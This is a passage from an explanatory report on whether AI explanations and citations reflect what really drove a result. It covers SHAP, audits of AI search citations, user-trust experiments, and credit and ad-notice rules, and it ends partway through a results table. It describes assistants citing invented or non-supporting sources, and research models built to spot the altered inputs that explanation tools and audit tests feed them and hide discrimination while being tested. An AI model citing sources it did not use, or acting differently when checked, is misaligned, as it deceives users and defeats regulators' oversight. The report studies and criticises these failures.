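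Some researchers recommend causal language for good reasons. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) argues that an explanation should identify the mechanisms of cause and effect behind a prediction, since a description alone does not explain why the model made it. A SHAP table contains no mechanisms, so a language model that supplies one must get it elsewhere, usually from its general knowledge.

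He and Martens give an example from a model that predicted which football team would have the man of the match. One text said that 22 fouls had hurt the team's chances, "likely reflecting a lack of discipline that may have disrupted their rhythm". The SHAP table did not include any information about discipline or rhythm. The researchers considered the text arguably faithful because it gave the correct ranks, directions and values.

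Their accuracy measures, like those of Musicco and colleagues, cover only ranks, directions and values, so they don't measure how often the explanations include a made-up cause. The error rates above could therefore be low even if most explanations included one. Finding out would require a separate count of causal claims.

### Accurate prose about misleading scores

He and Martens use "faithful" to mean that the prose matches the SHAP table, and assume that the table accurately reflects the model. If that assumption is wrong, prose that matches the table perfectly will also misrepresent the model.

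Dana's case shows how this can happen. The model goes only by postcode, but it refused 36 of the 42 applicants with high debts. One common way of calculating SHAP asks how the share of refusals changes as each fact about Dana becomes known:

| Known facts about Dana | Share of matching applicants refused |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| High debt | 86% |
| Postcode | 100% |
| High debt and postcode | 100% |

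SHAP averages the effect of each fact over every order in which the facts could become known. If debt comes first, it raises the share from 40% to 86%, or 46 points. If it comes after the postcode, it adds nothing, so its score is the average, 23 points. The postcode adds 60 points if it comes first and 14 if second, for a score of 37. The two scores add up to the full 60-point difference between the average applicant and Dana, but 23 of those points go to debt, which the model never uses.

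This happens because debt and postcode are correlated, so Dana's debt helps predict her postcode. Another common version of SHAP avoids this by combining Dana's debt with postcodes drawn at random from all the applicants. Debt then gets 0 points and the postcode gets all 60. The lender's developers choose which version to use, and Dana is unlikely to learn of their choice from her letter.

With the first version, a language model could accurately write that Dana's postcode mattered most and that her debt also counted against her. The text would pass every check of rank, direction and value. Dana would learn about the postcode, which is an improvement on her original letter, but she might still spend a year paying off debt to no effect.

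Calculating the lender's scores with a second method wouldn't confirm them, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie (2026) applied SHAP and several alternatives to internal features of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, as it classified sentences as positive or negative. The methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but they poorly matched how the output changed when Xie switched features off or strengthened them.

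That experiment covered one small model and features inside it, so it doesn't show how accurate SHAP is for loan applications. It does support checking the scores by rerunning the model with a lower debt. From that check, the lender would learn that the sentence about debt should be removed from Dana's letter.

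## Audits of citations in live search and chat products

Outside auditors can check a commercial product's citations without the company's help. An auditor types in a question, saves the answer, opens each link, and judges whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. The auditor sees what an ordinary user would see, but usually can't find out why the product gave that answer. To repeat the planting test, for example, auditors would have to control the documents that the model receives, and a live search product picks its own from the web.

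An audit of this kind measures citation correctness, which is whether the cited page supports the sentence. Even when it does, the auditor doesn't know whether the model used the page to produce the answer. A citation to a page that doesn't support the sentence gives readers no reason to believe the sentence, even if the model used that page.

Audits set an upper limit on the share of citations that are faithful, because a faithful citation must also be correct. If 70% of a product's citations support their claims, anywhere from 0% to 70% of its citations could be faithful.

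### Citation recall and precision

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang used human raters to measure the citation recall and citation precision of four early AI search engines. Recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and precision is the share of citations that support their statements. Suppose an answer makes ten statements, five of which have one citation each, and four of those citations fully support their statements. Precision is then 80%, but recall is 40%.

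Precision averaged 74.5%, so about a quarter of the citations did not support the statements they were attached to. Microsoft's Bing Chat had a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 58.7%. Its users would usually find support when they opened a link, but about four in ten statements lacked full support. NeevaAI had higher recall (67.6%) and lower precision (72.0%).

These products are long out of date, but the two measures are still useful because a company can improve one while making the other worse. A product that cites a page only when the match is obvious will have high precision but leave many statements without a source.

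### Tracing a quotation to its article

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a piece of text. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published the next month in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports the results. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and gave them to eight tools, making 1,600 queries in total. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, and checked by hand whether the article, publisher and address were right. They had chosen only excerpts for which Google listed the original among its first three results, so the task was easy for an ordinary search engine.

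The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts but expressed doubt in only 15 responses, and it never declined to answer. Grok 3's responses to its 200 queries included 154 citations that led to error pages.

The task resembles what an application does when it adds citations to a finished text. It was easier because the tools had the exact words to search for, but harder because only one article was correct, whereas any page that supports a sentence can serve as a citation for it. The 60% is therefore not an estimate of how many ordinary citations fail. The researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, and in those cases the researchers expected a tool to report that it could not find the article, not to name another one.

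A link to the wrong article is more misleading than a dead link. Anyone who clicks a dead link will notice the problem, but a real article in a respected newspaper looks like a sound source until someone reads it. DeepSeek made this kind of error, crediting the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

### News answers in 18 countries

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of four assistants. Twenty-two broadcasters asked the assistants 30 common news questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", in May and June 2025. Their journalists, 271 in total, rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written them.

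Among other tasks, the journalists judged whether the assistant's sources supported its claims. They counted a problem as significant if it materially affected the sourcing or if the answer had no direct source. The percentages below are calculated from the study's raw counts and exclude the 1–2% of answers that the journalists could not rate.

| Assistant | Answers | Significant sourcing problems | Some problems | No problems |
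|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 72% | 13% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 24% | 35% | 40% |
| Copilot | 675 | 15% | 23% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 15% | 29% | 54% |

Across all four assistants, 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems. Gemini accounts for more than half of these, and without it the rate falls to 18%. Gemini also most often gave no direct links or made unverifiable claims about its sources. Those answers are hard to check, but they don't contain a link that only appears to support them. Gemini's 72% rate of significant sourcing problems is therefore not the rate at which its links failed.

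These percentages are also not comparable with those of Liu, Zhang and Liang, who counted individual citations. An answer with more citations has more chances to include a wrong one. If each of five citations in an answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 41% of such answers would contain at least one wrong citation.

Some of the failures would be hard for a user to spot. ChatGPT gave a Swiss broadcaster a detailed answer on China's exports, but many of its numbers appeared in neither of the sources it cited. Perplexity claimed that the German news program *Tagesschau* describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the *Tagesschau* page it cited does not describe it that way. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three in its answer. One of the other six was a 2012 article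 about a mumps outbreak.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that give an impression of thorough research but don't support the claims. The term describes their effect well, but the journalists saw only the finished answers, so they couldn't know how the links got there. For instance, the application may have listed every result of a search, including the mumps article.

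The wording of the questions may have contributed. Each one began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which could have encouraged assistants to list pages they would otherwise have left out. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they are campaigning for more control over how AI companies use their work, but their project teams checked that there was clear evidence for each significant problem.

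The results describe the assistants of mid-2025, when the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-4o by default. Between the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, and this one, the share of answers given to the BBC that had a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No 2026 round appears to have followed, and in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

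### Medical answers

Checking a medical citation can take a doctor's time, which limits how many an audit can cover. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, addressed this with SourceCheckup, an automated system. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, a summary of the work, describes how it operates:

1. It generates medical questions like those that people post on health forums.
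2. It puts each question to a language model and collects the answer and its sources.
3. It splits the answer into individual statements.
4. It checks each statement against the sources to see whether they support it.

The researchers tested five leading models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Most of the models often failed to provide relevant sources, and four of the five invented a significant share of the sources they cited.

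The automatic checker agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the comparison favors the checker, because a consensus cancels out some of the individual doctors' mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than another single doctor. The journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), adds that doctors' independent assessments supported the results. The study tested language models, though, and a company building a medical product on one could add its own search and checks.

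An invented reference is fairly easy to catch because the article doesn't exist, but a real article about the wrong drug or disease is harder to spot. Suppose an assistant tells a doctor that a drug is safe for patients with kidney disease, and cites a real trial of a different drug from the same family. The link works, the journal is reputable, and the trial's conclusion matches the assistant's sentence except for the drug's name. A doctor in a hurry could easily accept the citation, and so could an auditor who checks only that the article exists and is on the right topic. To catch the error, the rule for judging citations has to require that the article cover the same drug, the same disease and similar patients.

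### What users vote for

Few users check citations as carefully as an auditor does, so the number of links may impress them more than what the links contain. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in users' votes. Visitors to their public website asked questions of their choice, saw answers from two unnamed AI search models side by side, and could vote for the one they preferred. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models.

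They published the votes and the web addresses that the models retrieved. With these records, an outsider could check whether a cited page was among those retrieved, which is the first of Wallat and colleagues' three conditions for a faithful citation, but couldn't tell whether the page influenced the answer.

To separate the appeal of citations from the overall quality of the models, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning the results of paired contests into scores. They added a term for the difference between the two answers:

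P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β*d*))

Here s_A and s_B are the overall scores of the two models, and *d* is how far answer A leads answer B on some feature, such as the number of citations, measured on a normalized scale. A positive β means voters tended to choose the answer with more of that feature. For the number of citations, β was 0.209.

The researchers then had a language model judge, for about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. β was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong models, an answer that led by one unit on the normalized scale for either type of citation would have about a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

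Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The votes are consistent with that conclusion but don't show that irrelevant citations won any votes, because answers with more citations may also be better in other ways, such as covering more of the question. Voters also preferred longer answers (β = 0.334), which have room for more citations of every kind. The researchers describe their analysis as purely correlational and acknowledge that citation counts may correlate with accuracy and coverage.

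Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (β = −0.071). The researchers read some of the losing answers and found two likely reasons: the articles were often too broad for the question, or the question needed more recent information. Voters may have been reacting to a poor answer rather than showing distrust of Wikipedia.

The label "irrelevant" also covers more than off-topic pages. The language model had to choose among three labels, and none was for a page that is on the right subject but doesn't contain the claim. When the researchers inspected citations labeled irrelevant, they found that some linked to loosely related pages and some were attached to claims that differed only subtly from the source. A voter who opened such a page might reasonably have found it useful. Most voters may also never have opened the links, in which case we can't tell from the votes whether people can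 recognize a bad citation when they look at one.

A randomized trial can separate the effect of citations on trust from the effects of an answer's length, accuracy and coverage. Researchers would show everyone the same answer but randomly assign who sees it with citations, so the citations would be the only systematic reason for a difference in trust between the groups. Researchers could also show a third group irrelevant citations, and at least one trial has tested citations picked at random.

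## Templated reasons in advertising and credit

Outside auditors can sometimes check a templated reason against what actually produced the result, which they can rarely do with citations. Anyone can buy an ad on Facebook, choose who should see it, and compare that choice with the reason Facebook gives users for seeing the ad. In the United States, lenders must base the reasons they give for refusing credit on the factors they actually used, so a regulator can compare a refusal letter with the scoring system.

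### From a score to a sentence

An automated lender typically produces the reasons in a refusal letter as follows:

1. The model turns the applicant's details into a score, and the application refuses anyone below a pass mark.
2. The application compares the applicant with a reference, such as people who passed.
3. It calculates how much each factor contributed to the difference, and ranks the factors.
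4. It keeps the top few.
5. It looks up the prewritten sentence, or reason code, for each of them and prints it.

The credit score may not have decided the case. Some lenders automatically refuse anyone who has gone bankrupt, for example, or have an employee review borderline scores. If the AI application still takes its reasons from the score, the refusal letter may give reasons from a stage that the applicant passed. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules on refusal notices, requires lenders to take the reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If a single fact triggered an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

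A templated reason can also be wrong when the ranking of factors is right. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, treat a borrower's credit limit, balance and share of the limit in use as one factor, because any two of them determine the third. If this factor ranks first, the ranking does not show whether the balance is too high or the limit too low, but the lender still has to choose which reason to state. That choice may affect whether the applicant pays down the balance or asks for a higher limit.

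### Two standard rankings of one refusal

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or it can make the same comparison with the average for all applicants.

These methods can give different answers. In an invented example, a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 120 to pass. Sam applies and scores 95.

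| Factor | Sam | Average of those who barely passed | Sam's gap | Average of all applicants | Sam's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | −25 | 50 | −30 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 25 | 35 | −10 | 62 | −37 |
| Missed payments | 50 | 42 | +8 | 48 | +2 |
| Total | 95 | 122 | −27 | 160 | −65 |

The first method gives the length of Sam's credit history as the top reason, and the second gives the share of the credit limit in use. People who barely passed also tend to be close to their limits, so Sam's card use looks fairly normal next to theirs.

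Sam did lose points for both reasons, but only one is much use to know. If the lender gives up to 70 points for low card use, Sam could gain as many as 45 by paying down the cards, and needs only 25. Building a longer credit history takes years. If the letter gives only the first method's top reason, Sam may wait years for a loan that Sam could have had within a few months.

Even if the lender gives both reasons, the letter may omit other factors, because a model can use dozens and the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. The choice of comparison group then determines which factors the letter omits.

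Complex models have the same problem. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and used the same model to compare one applicant with two groups of people who had barely passed. The applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available credit. Late payments contributed most to the applicant's shortfall when the comparison group was a broad sample. Card use contributed most when the group had payment histories more similar to the applicant's and used 27% of their credit on average.

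*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that turning the legal idea of a "principal reason" into one of these formulas risks "a misleading degree of specificity". In Sam's case, the lender could calculate every gap precisely and still not know which of the two reasons was the main one.

### Factors that count only together

Sam's lender adds up points, so each factor has its own share of the total. In more complex models, a combination of factors can have a joint effect on the score, and the lender must decide how to divide that effect among them. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a 2022 paper by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes using a version of SHAP's averaging to divide the difference between the refused applicant's score and an approved applicant's score.

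*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how this can leave out the factors an applicant most needs to hear about. In its example, a short credit history and high card use raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. On their own, missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share of the risk score under the averaging method | Improvement from correcting this factor alone |
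|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, even though correcting the card use alone would help more than correcting either. If the credit record misstated the card use, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by how much correcting each one would help does not always work. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a model might add a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would attribute the penalty to neither factor.

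### Leaving reasons out to protect a model

Lenders may also want to reveal as little as possible, because a competitor could submit many applications and use the decisions and explanations to copy the model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a way to protect models made of if-then rules. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant under two rules, one about low income and one about unemployment. The paper argues that the explanation can give just one of these reasons and still be faithful, as long as it adds that there may be others.

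They also let the lender add conditions that the rule does not contain. If the rule refuses anyone with an income below $5,000, the lender may say it refused an applicant for having an income below $5,000 and being 20 or younger. They justify this by noting that the lender could have split the rule in two, one for each age group, without changing any decision. But age made no difference to the decision, so naming it is misleading even though the details about the applicant are accurate. The applicant could reasonably expect a different answer after turning 21, but would be refused again at the same income.

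### What Facebook's ad notices left out

Facebook users can click on an ad and ask why they are seeing it. In 2018, the usual notice gave one reason, such as an interest in electronic music, and then added, "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad". Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) tested these notices in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* by becoming advertisers.

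The researchers recruited 35 colleagues and relatives to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw and the notices that came with them. They then bought ads for vacations in Saarbrücken or Nice, targeted at these volunteers. To get the ads delivered, they chose attributes that the volunteers had, kept the audiences small, and mostly bid €25 per thousand views instead of the €7–8 Facebook suggested. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer. They collected 254 notices from 14 people and knew exactly what targeting they had chosen for the ad behind each one.

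In 79 campaigns, the researchers required two or three attributes at once. Every volunteer who saw these ads had all of the attributes, but no notice ever named more than one. The choice followed a pattern:

- Among attributes of the same type, the notice named the most common one, in all 52 notices that tested this. An ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) gave video games as the reason.
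- Among different types, demographic attributes came first, then interests, then the advertiser's own contact lists, and finally behavior.
- Notices never mentioned exclusions, such as an ad for people who do *not* have a certain interest.
- When the attribute came from a data broker (a company that sells information about people), the notice named the broker but not the attribute, which could be something like a person's income level.

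The reason shown was therefore a real one, but often the least informative. To hide a sensitive attribute, an advertiser could add a second that nearly everybody had, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, which 2 billion people did. If the pattern held, the notice would give that second attribute as the reason. The rule about behavior could also hide what users care about most, since earlier research had found that people often consider behavioral data more sensitive than demographic data.

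The notices also suggested reasons that were false. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, but every notice named the user's own location and said that the advertiser "may" want to reach people who lived in or near it. Andreou and colleagues call this misleading rather than incorrect because of the word "may", and do not think it was deliberate.

A sample of 14 people is enough to prove that notices were sometimes incomplete, since that takes only one example. It is weaker evidence for the pattern, especially for the order of types, because some combinations had only one to three campaigns. The test also covered only the advertiser's choices. Facebook then used an auction and an algorithm to decide which eligible people saw the ad, and the researchers left that step for future work.

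Incomplete notices also limit what outsiders can learn about advertisers. *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency* (2019) relied on notices that the news organization ProPublica had collected from volunteers, because no other public source showed how political advertisers on Facebook chose their audiences. Each notice listed at most one attribute, so the researchers could see only part of the targeting.

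### More accurate notices about less important choices

Facebook's notices have since improved in some respects. In 2019, Facebook said the notices would list the advertiser's choices, including profile information, interests and location. *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses* (2022) reports that the notices "correctly reflected our targeting parameters". In 2023, Facebook's parent company, Meta, added a section on how the user's past activity had influenced the ad.

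Advertisers have been handing more of the targeting over to Meta. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) describes Meta's Advantage+ tools, which use AI to find an audience from people's browsing, purchases and reactions to earlier ads. The advertiser no longer has to specify age or interests. A notice can then list the advertiser's choices accurately and still explain almost nothing about why someone saw the ad, because a model made the important targeting choices.

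Castleman and Korolova collected ads and notices from 201 Facebook users in early 2024. They asked a random half to tell Facebook to show fewer ads about either parenting or weight control. The requests did not significantly change how many such ads these users saw, and the notices did not help them find out why they were still seeing the ads. Most notices on ads for local businesses did not mention local targeting.

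The researchers hypothesize that the shift to AI is to blame. They did not buy the ads, so unlike Andreou and colleagues they could not compare the notices with the advertisers' real settings. A shop might have chosen a whole country as its audience and left Meta's model to find the people nearby. The notice would then describe the shop's choice accurately but would not help users understand why they saw the ad.

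The section on users' activity might fill this gap. According to Castleman and Korolova, it comes from machine-learning models similar to those that help choose the ads. But similar models can rely on different things, so outsiders would need to test whether the listed activity influenced the ad.

### US law asks for the actual reasons

Unlike Facebook, which wrote its own promises about ad notices, US lenders have a legal duty to explain their refusals. This duty dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it was meant to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they have to explain their refusals. They say it was also meant to help applicants correct mistakes and improve their chances.

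Lenders must give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under the CFPB's interpretation, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and lenders may not leave out a principal one. If the age of an applicant's car counted against them, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. Dana's letter would break this rule because it blamed a debt that the model never used.

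The lender must name the factors that actually led to the decision, but does not have to explain how or why they mattered. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". To comply, the lender must also be able to tell which of the true factors were the principal ones, which was already difficult in Sam's case.

Lenders cannot meet this duty just by repeating the main factors behind a credit score they bought from another company. Those factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused the loan for another reason. A separate law may still require the lender to disclose the score factors.

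The CFPB issued two circulars about how the duty applies to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders that use complex algorithms. In announcing it, the CFPB (2022) said that these lenders must still give specific reasons, even if they don't understand their own models.

*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) discusses the bureau's sample checklist of reasons. In one example, an algorithm refuses someone credit because of their profession. Even if the lender believes profession matters because it predicts future income, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. Similarly, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop could not just write "purchasing history" and would probably have to name the type of shop or goods. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission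 alleged that CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit because they used businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

The CFPB lists both circulars under *Withdrawn Guidance*, with a withdrawal date of May 12, 2025. The statute, the regulation and the official interpretation still require lenders to give accurate reasons, because the circulars only explained the bureau's view of the law and added no requirements. But lenders have lost the bureau's clearest examples of what counts as too vague, and may be more willing to argue about which reasons are too vague.

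A change in the regulation also limits what applicants can do with an accurate reason. According to Shanklin and colleagues, a CFPB rule published in April 2026 removed the "effects test". Under that test, a policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender had not intended the harm. The rule kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently because of race, sex or other protected characteristics. But an applicant who learns that a neutral-looking factor led to a refusal now has weaker grounds for a complaint under the regulation.

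### European law asks for an account people can understand

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

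The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result. The explanation also had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

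This ruling requires the true cause and an explanation people can understand. The Court's suggestion would also have exposed the false reason in Dana's letter. But a company could still report only the changes that suit it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring, and the decision significantly affects them. The organization must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

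Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For uses such as credit scoring, those rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, postponing the rules could also delay its practical effect.

| Rule | Must the reason be the true cause? | Must people be able to understand it? |
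|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | Yes, but the lender need not explain how it counted | Partly; it must be specific, but its relevance may be unclear |
| EU data protection law, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Yes, the procedure actually applied | Yes |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | Implied at most; the article does not mention accuracy | Yes |

Courts may well read an accuracy requirement into Article 86, since a false explanation could hardly be "meaningful". But its wording is still easier to satisfy than the American rule, because an organization could accurately describe the AI system's role as giving an employee a risk score without identifying what had produced the score.

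### Acceptable reasons for a discriminatory model

The idea that giving reasons discourages discrimination depends on lenders having to give their real reasons. Three experiments tested whether someone could produce acceptable reasons for a discriminatory model's decisions.

In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji and colleagues trained complex models on data about income and rearrest. They then searched many simple sets of rules for ones that closely matched a model's decisions but looked fairer than the model, and found them both for whole models and for individual decisions. A company could publish such rules as its explanation, and anyone who checked them against the model's past decisions would find that the two mostly agreed.

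In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built a model that could recognize the altered records these methods feed to it, which often don't resemble any real person's. The model discriminated when it received a real record, but used a harmless factor when it received an altered one. LIME and SHAP then often reported the harmless factor as the most important. The researchers demonstrated this on data about rearrest, crime rates and credit.

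In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested how misleading explanations affect people's trust in a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and produced several explanations of it. Some explanations replaced race and gender with acceptable factors correlated with them, but still closely matched the model's decisions. Participants with a background in law were almost ten times as likely to trust the model after seeing one of these as after seeing one that revealed the use of race and gender. The participants had no access to the model, so their trust was reasonable given the information they had.

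These experiments show that an explanation can agree with a discriminatory model and still hide the discrimination. They don't show that any lender does this. The researchers designed the models and explanations for this purpose, and a company that copied them would take a legal risk and leave evidence in its code. The attack on LIME and SHAP also requires building a model specifically to deceive, whereas a company that only wanted an explanation it was comfortable with could try several explanation methods and keep the one it liked.

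Requiring companies to pass a faithfulness test might not prevent this, because they could choose the test too. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either a bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy scores well on sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse the applicant without it.

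A regulator with access to the model could rerun real applications with only the applicant's race or postcode changed, rather than rely on the company's explanation or its choice of test. The altered applications would have to look realistic. Otherwise, a model like the one Slack and colleagues built could detect them and give unbiased decisions only during the test.

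## Experiments on what explanations do to users' trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations persuaded people by naming acceptable factors. Other experiments suggest that a reason can be persuasive without containing any information.

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, describes the best-known of these experiments. A researcher approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason (being in a rush) or a placebo reason that added no information (having to make copies).

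| Size of the request | Agreed, no reason | Agreed, placebo reason | Agreed, real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The placebo worked as well as the real reason for the small request but made no difference for the 20-page one. Only about 15 people heard each version of the small request. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that agreement depended on the kind of reason people heard, which suggests they were paying attention. An insurance refusal is more like the 20-page request, because the customer has money at stake and a motive to read carefully.

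In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues report a small lab study of an app that gives nutrition advice. People reported similar levels of trust whether the explanations were placebos or real. A study that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

A larger placebo test, in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used language models in place of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged the size of the error in a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their confidence averaged 3.81 without a written explanation, 3.95 with an explanation of the forecast, and 3.90 with a placebo, an explanation about a different week. The paper concludes that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its subject. But the placebo's effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051, against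 the usual threshold of 0.05). In a similar experiment in the paper, even the real explanations did not significantly raise confidence.

### Citations picked at random

A randomized trial can separate the appeal of citations from the appeal of better answers, which the Search Arena votes could not do. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They built a website where 303 people each asked ten questions of their choice. ChatGPT wrote the answers, the site cut them to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

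The site gave each person answers with no citations, one citation or five. To find relevant citations, it searched Google for pages that matched the answer. For some participants, it instead showed links it had found for other people's questions. None of the citations could have been faithful, because ChatGPT had written the answer before the search began.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education and other personal details, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, about a sixth of the standard deviation in the ratings. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, and only 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

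The paper's summary states that the increase in trust held "even when the citations were random". The researchers did not directly test random citations against no citations across all the answers, and 0.13 points is a very small difference. Their analysis also treats each participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. Some people rate everything highly, so the estimates are less certain than the published margins suggest.

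The lower trust in random citations is puzzling because participants rarely checked where citations led. Each citation appeared as a small number, so a random one looked the same as a relevant one until participants moved the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Answers whose random citations had been checked received an average trust rating of 7.55. If people checked a tenth of the answers with random citations, those low ratings would reduce the average for the whole group by less than 0.1 points. Much of the 0.27-point gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the groups.

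People who checked citations gave lower ratings, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check. When participants checked random citations, their ratings did not differ significantly from those for answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, p = 0.38). Trust in later answers also did not fall significantly after someone had found a random citation. A person who finds an unrelated web address under one answer may treat it as a mistake in that answer and still trust the citations in the next.

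### Can people tell when the answer is wrong?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured whether people accepted wrong answers, since more trust does no harm when the answers are correct. They recruited high school graduates and gave each of them eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem, and they earned $0.25 for each answer they judged correctly.

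The researchers randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was correct. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote this from the problem and the answer.
- The answer with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace.
- The answer with a summary of that trace by GPT-4o mini.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

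The one-sided explanation resembles the paragraph about the swollen cabinet in the insurance case, because its writer had to defend whatever answer it received.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 54.2% | 60.4% | 6.2 points |
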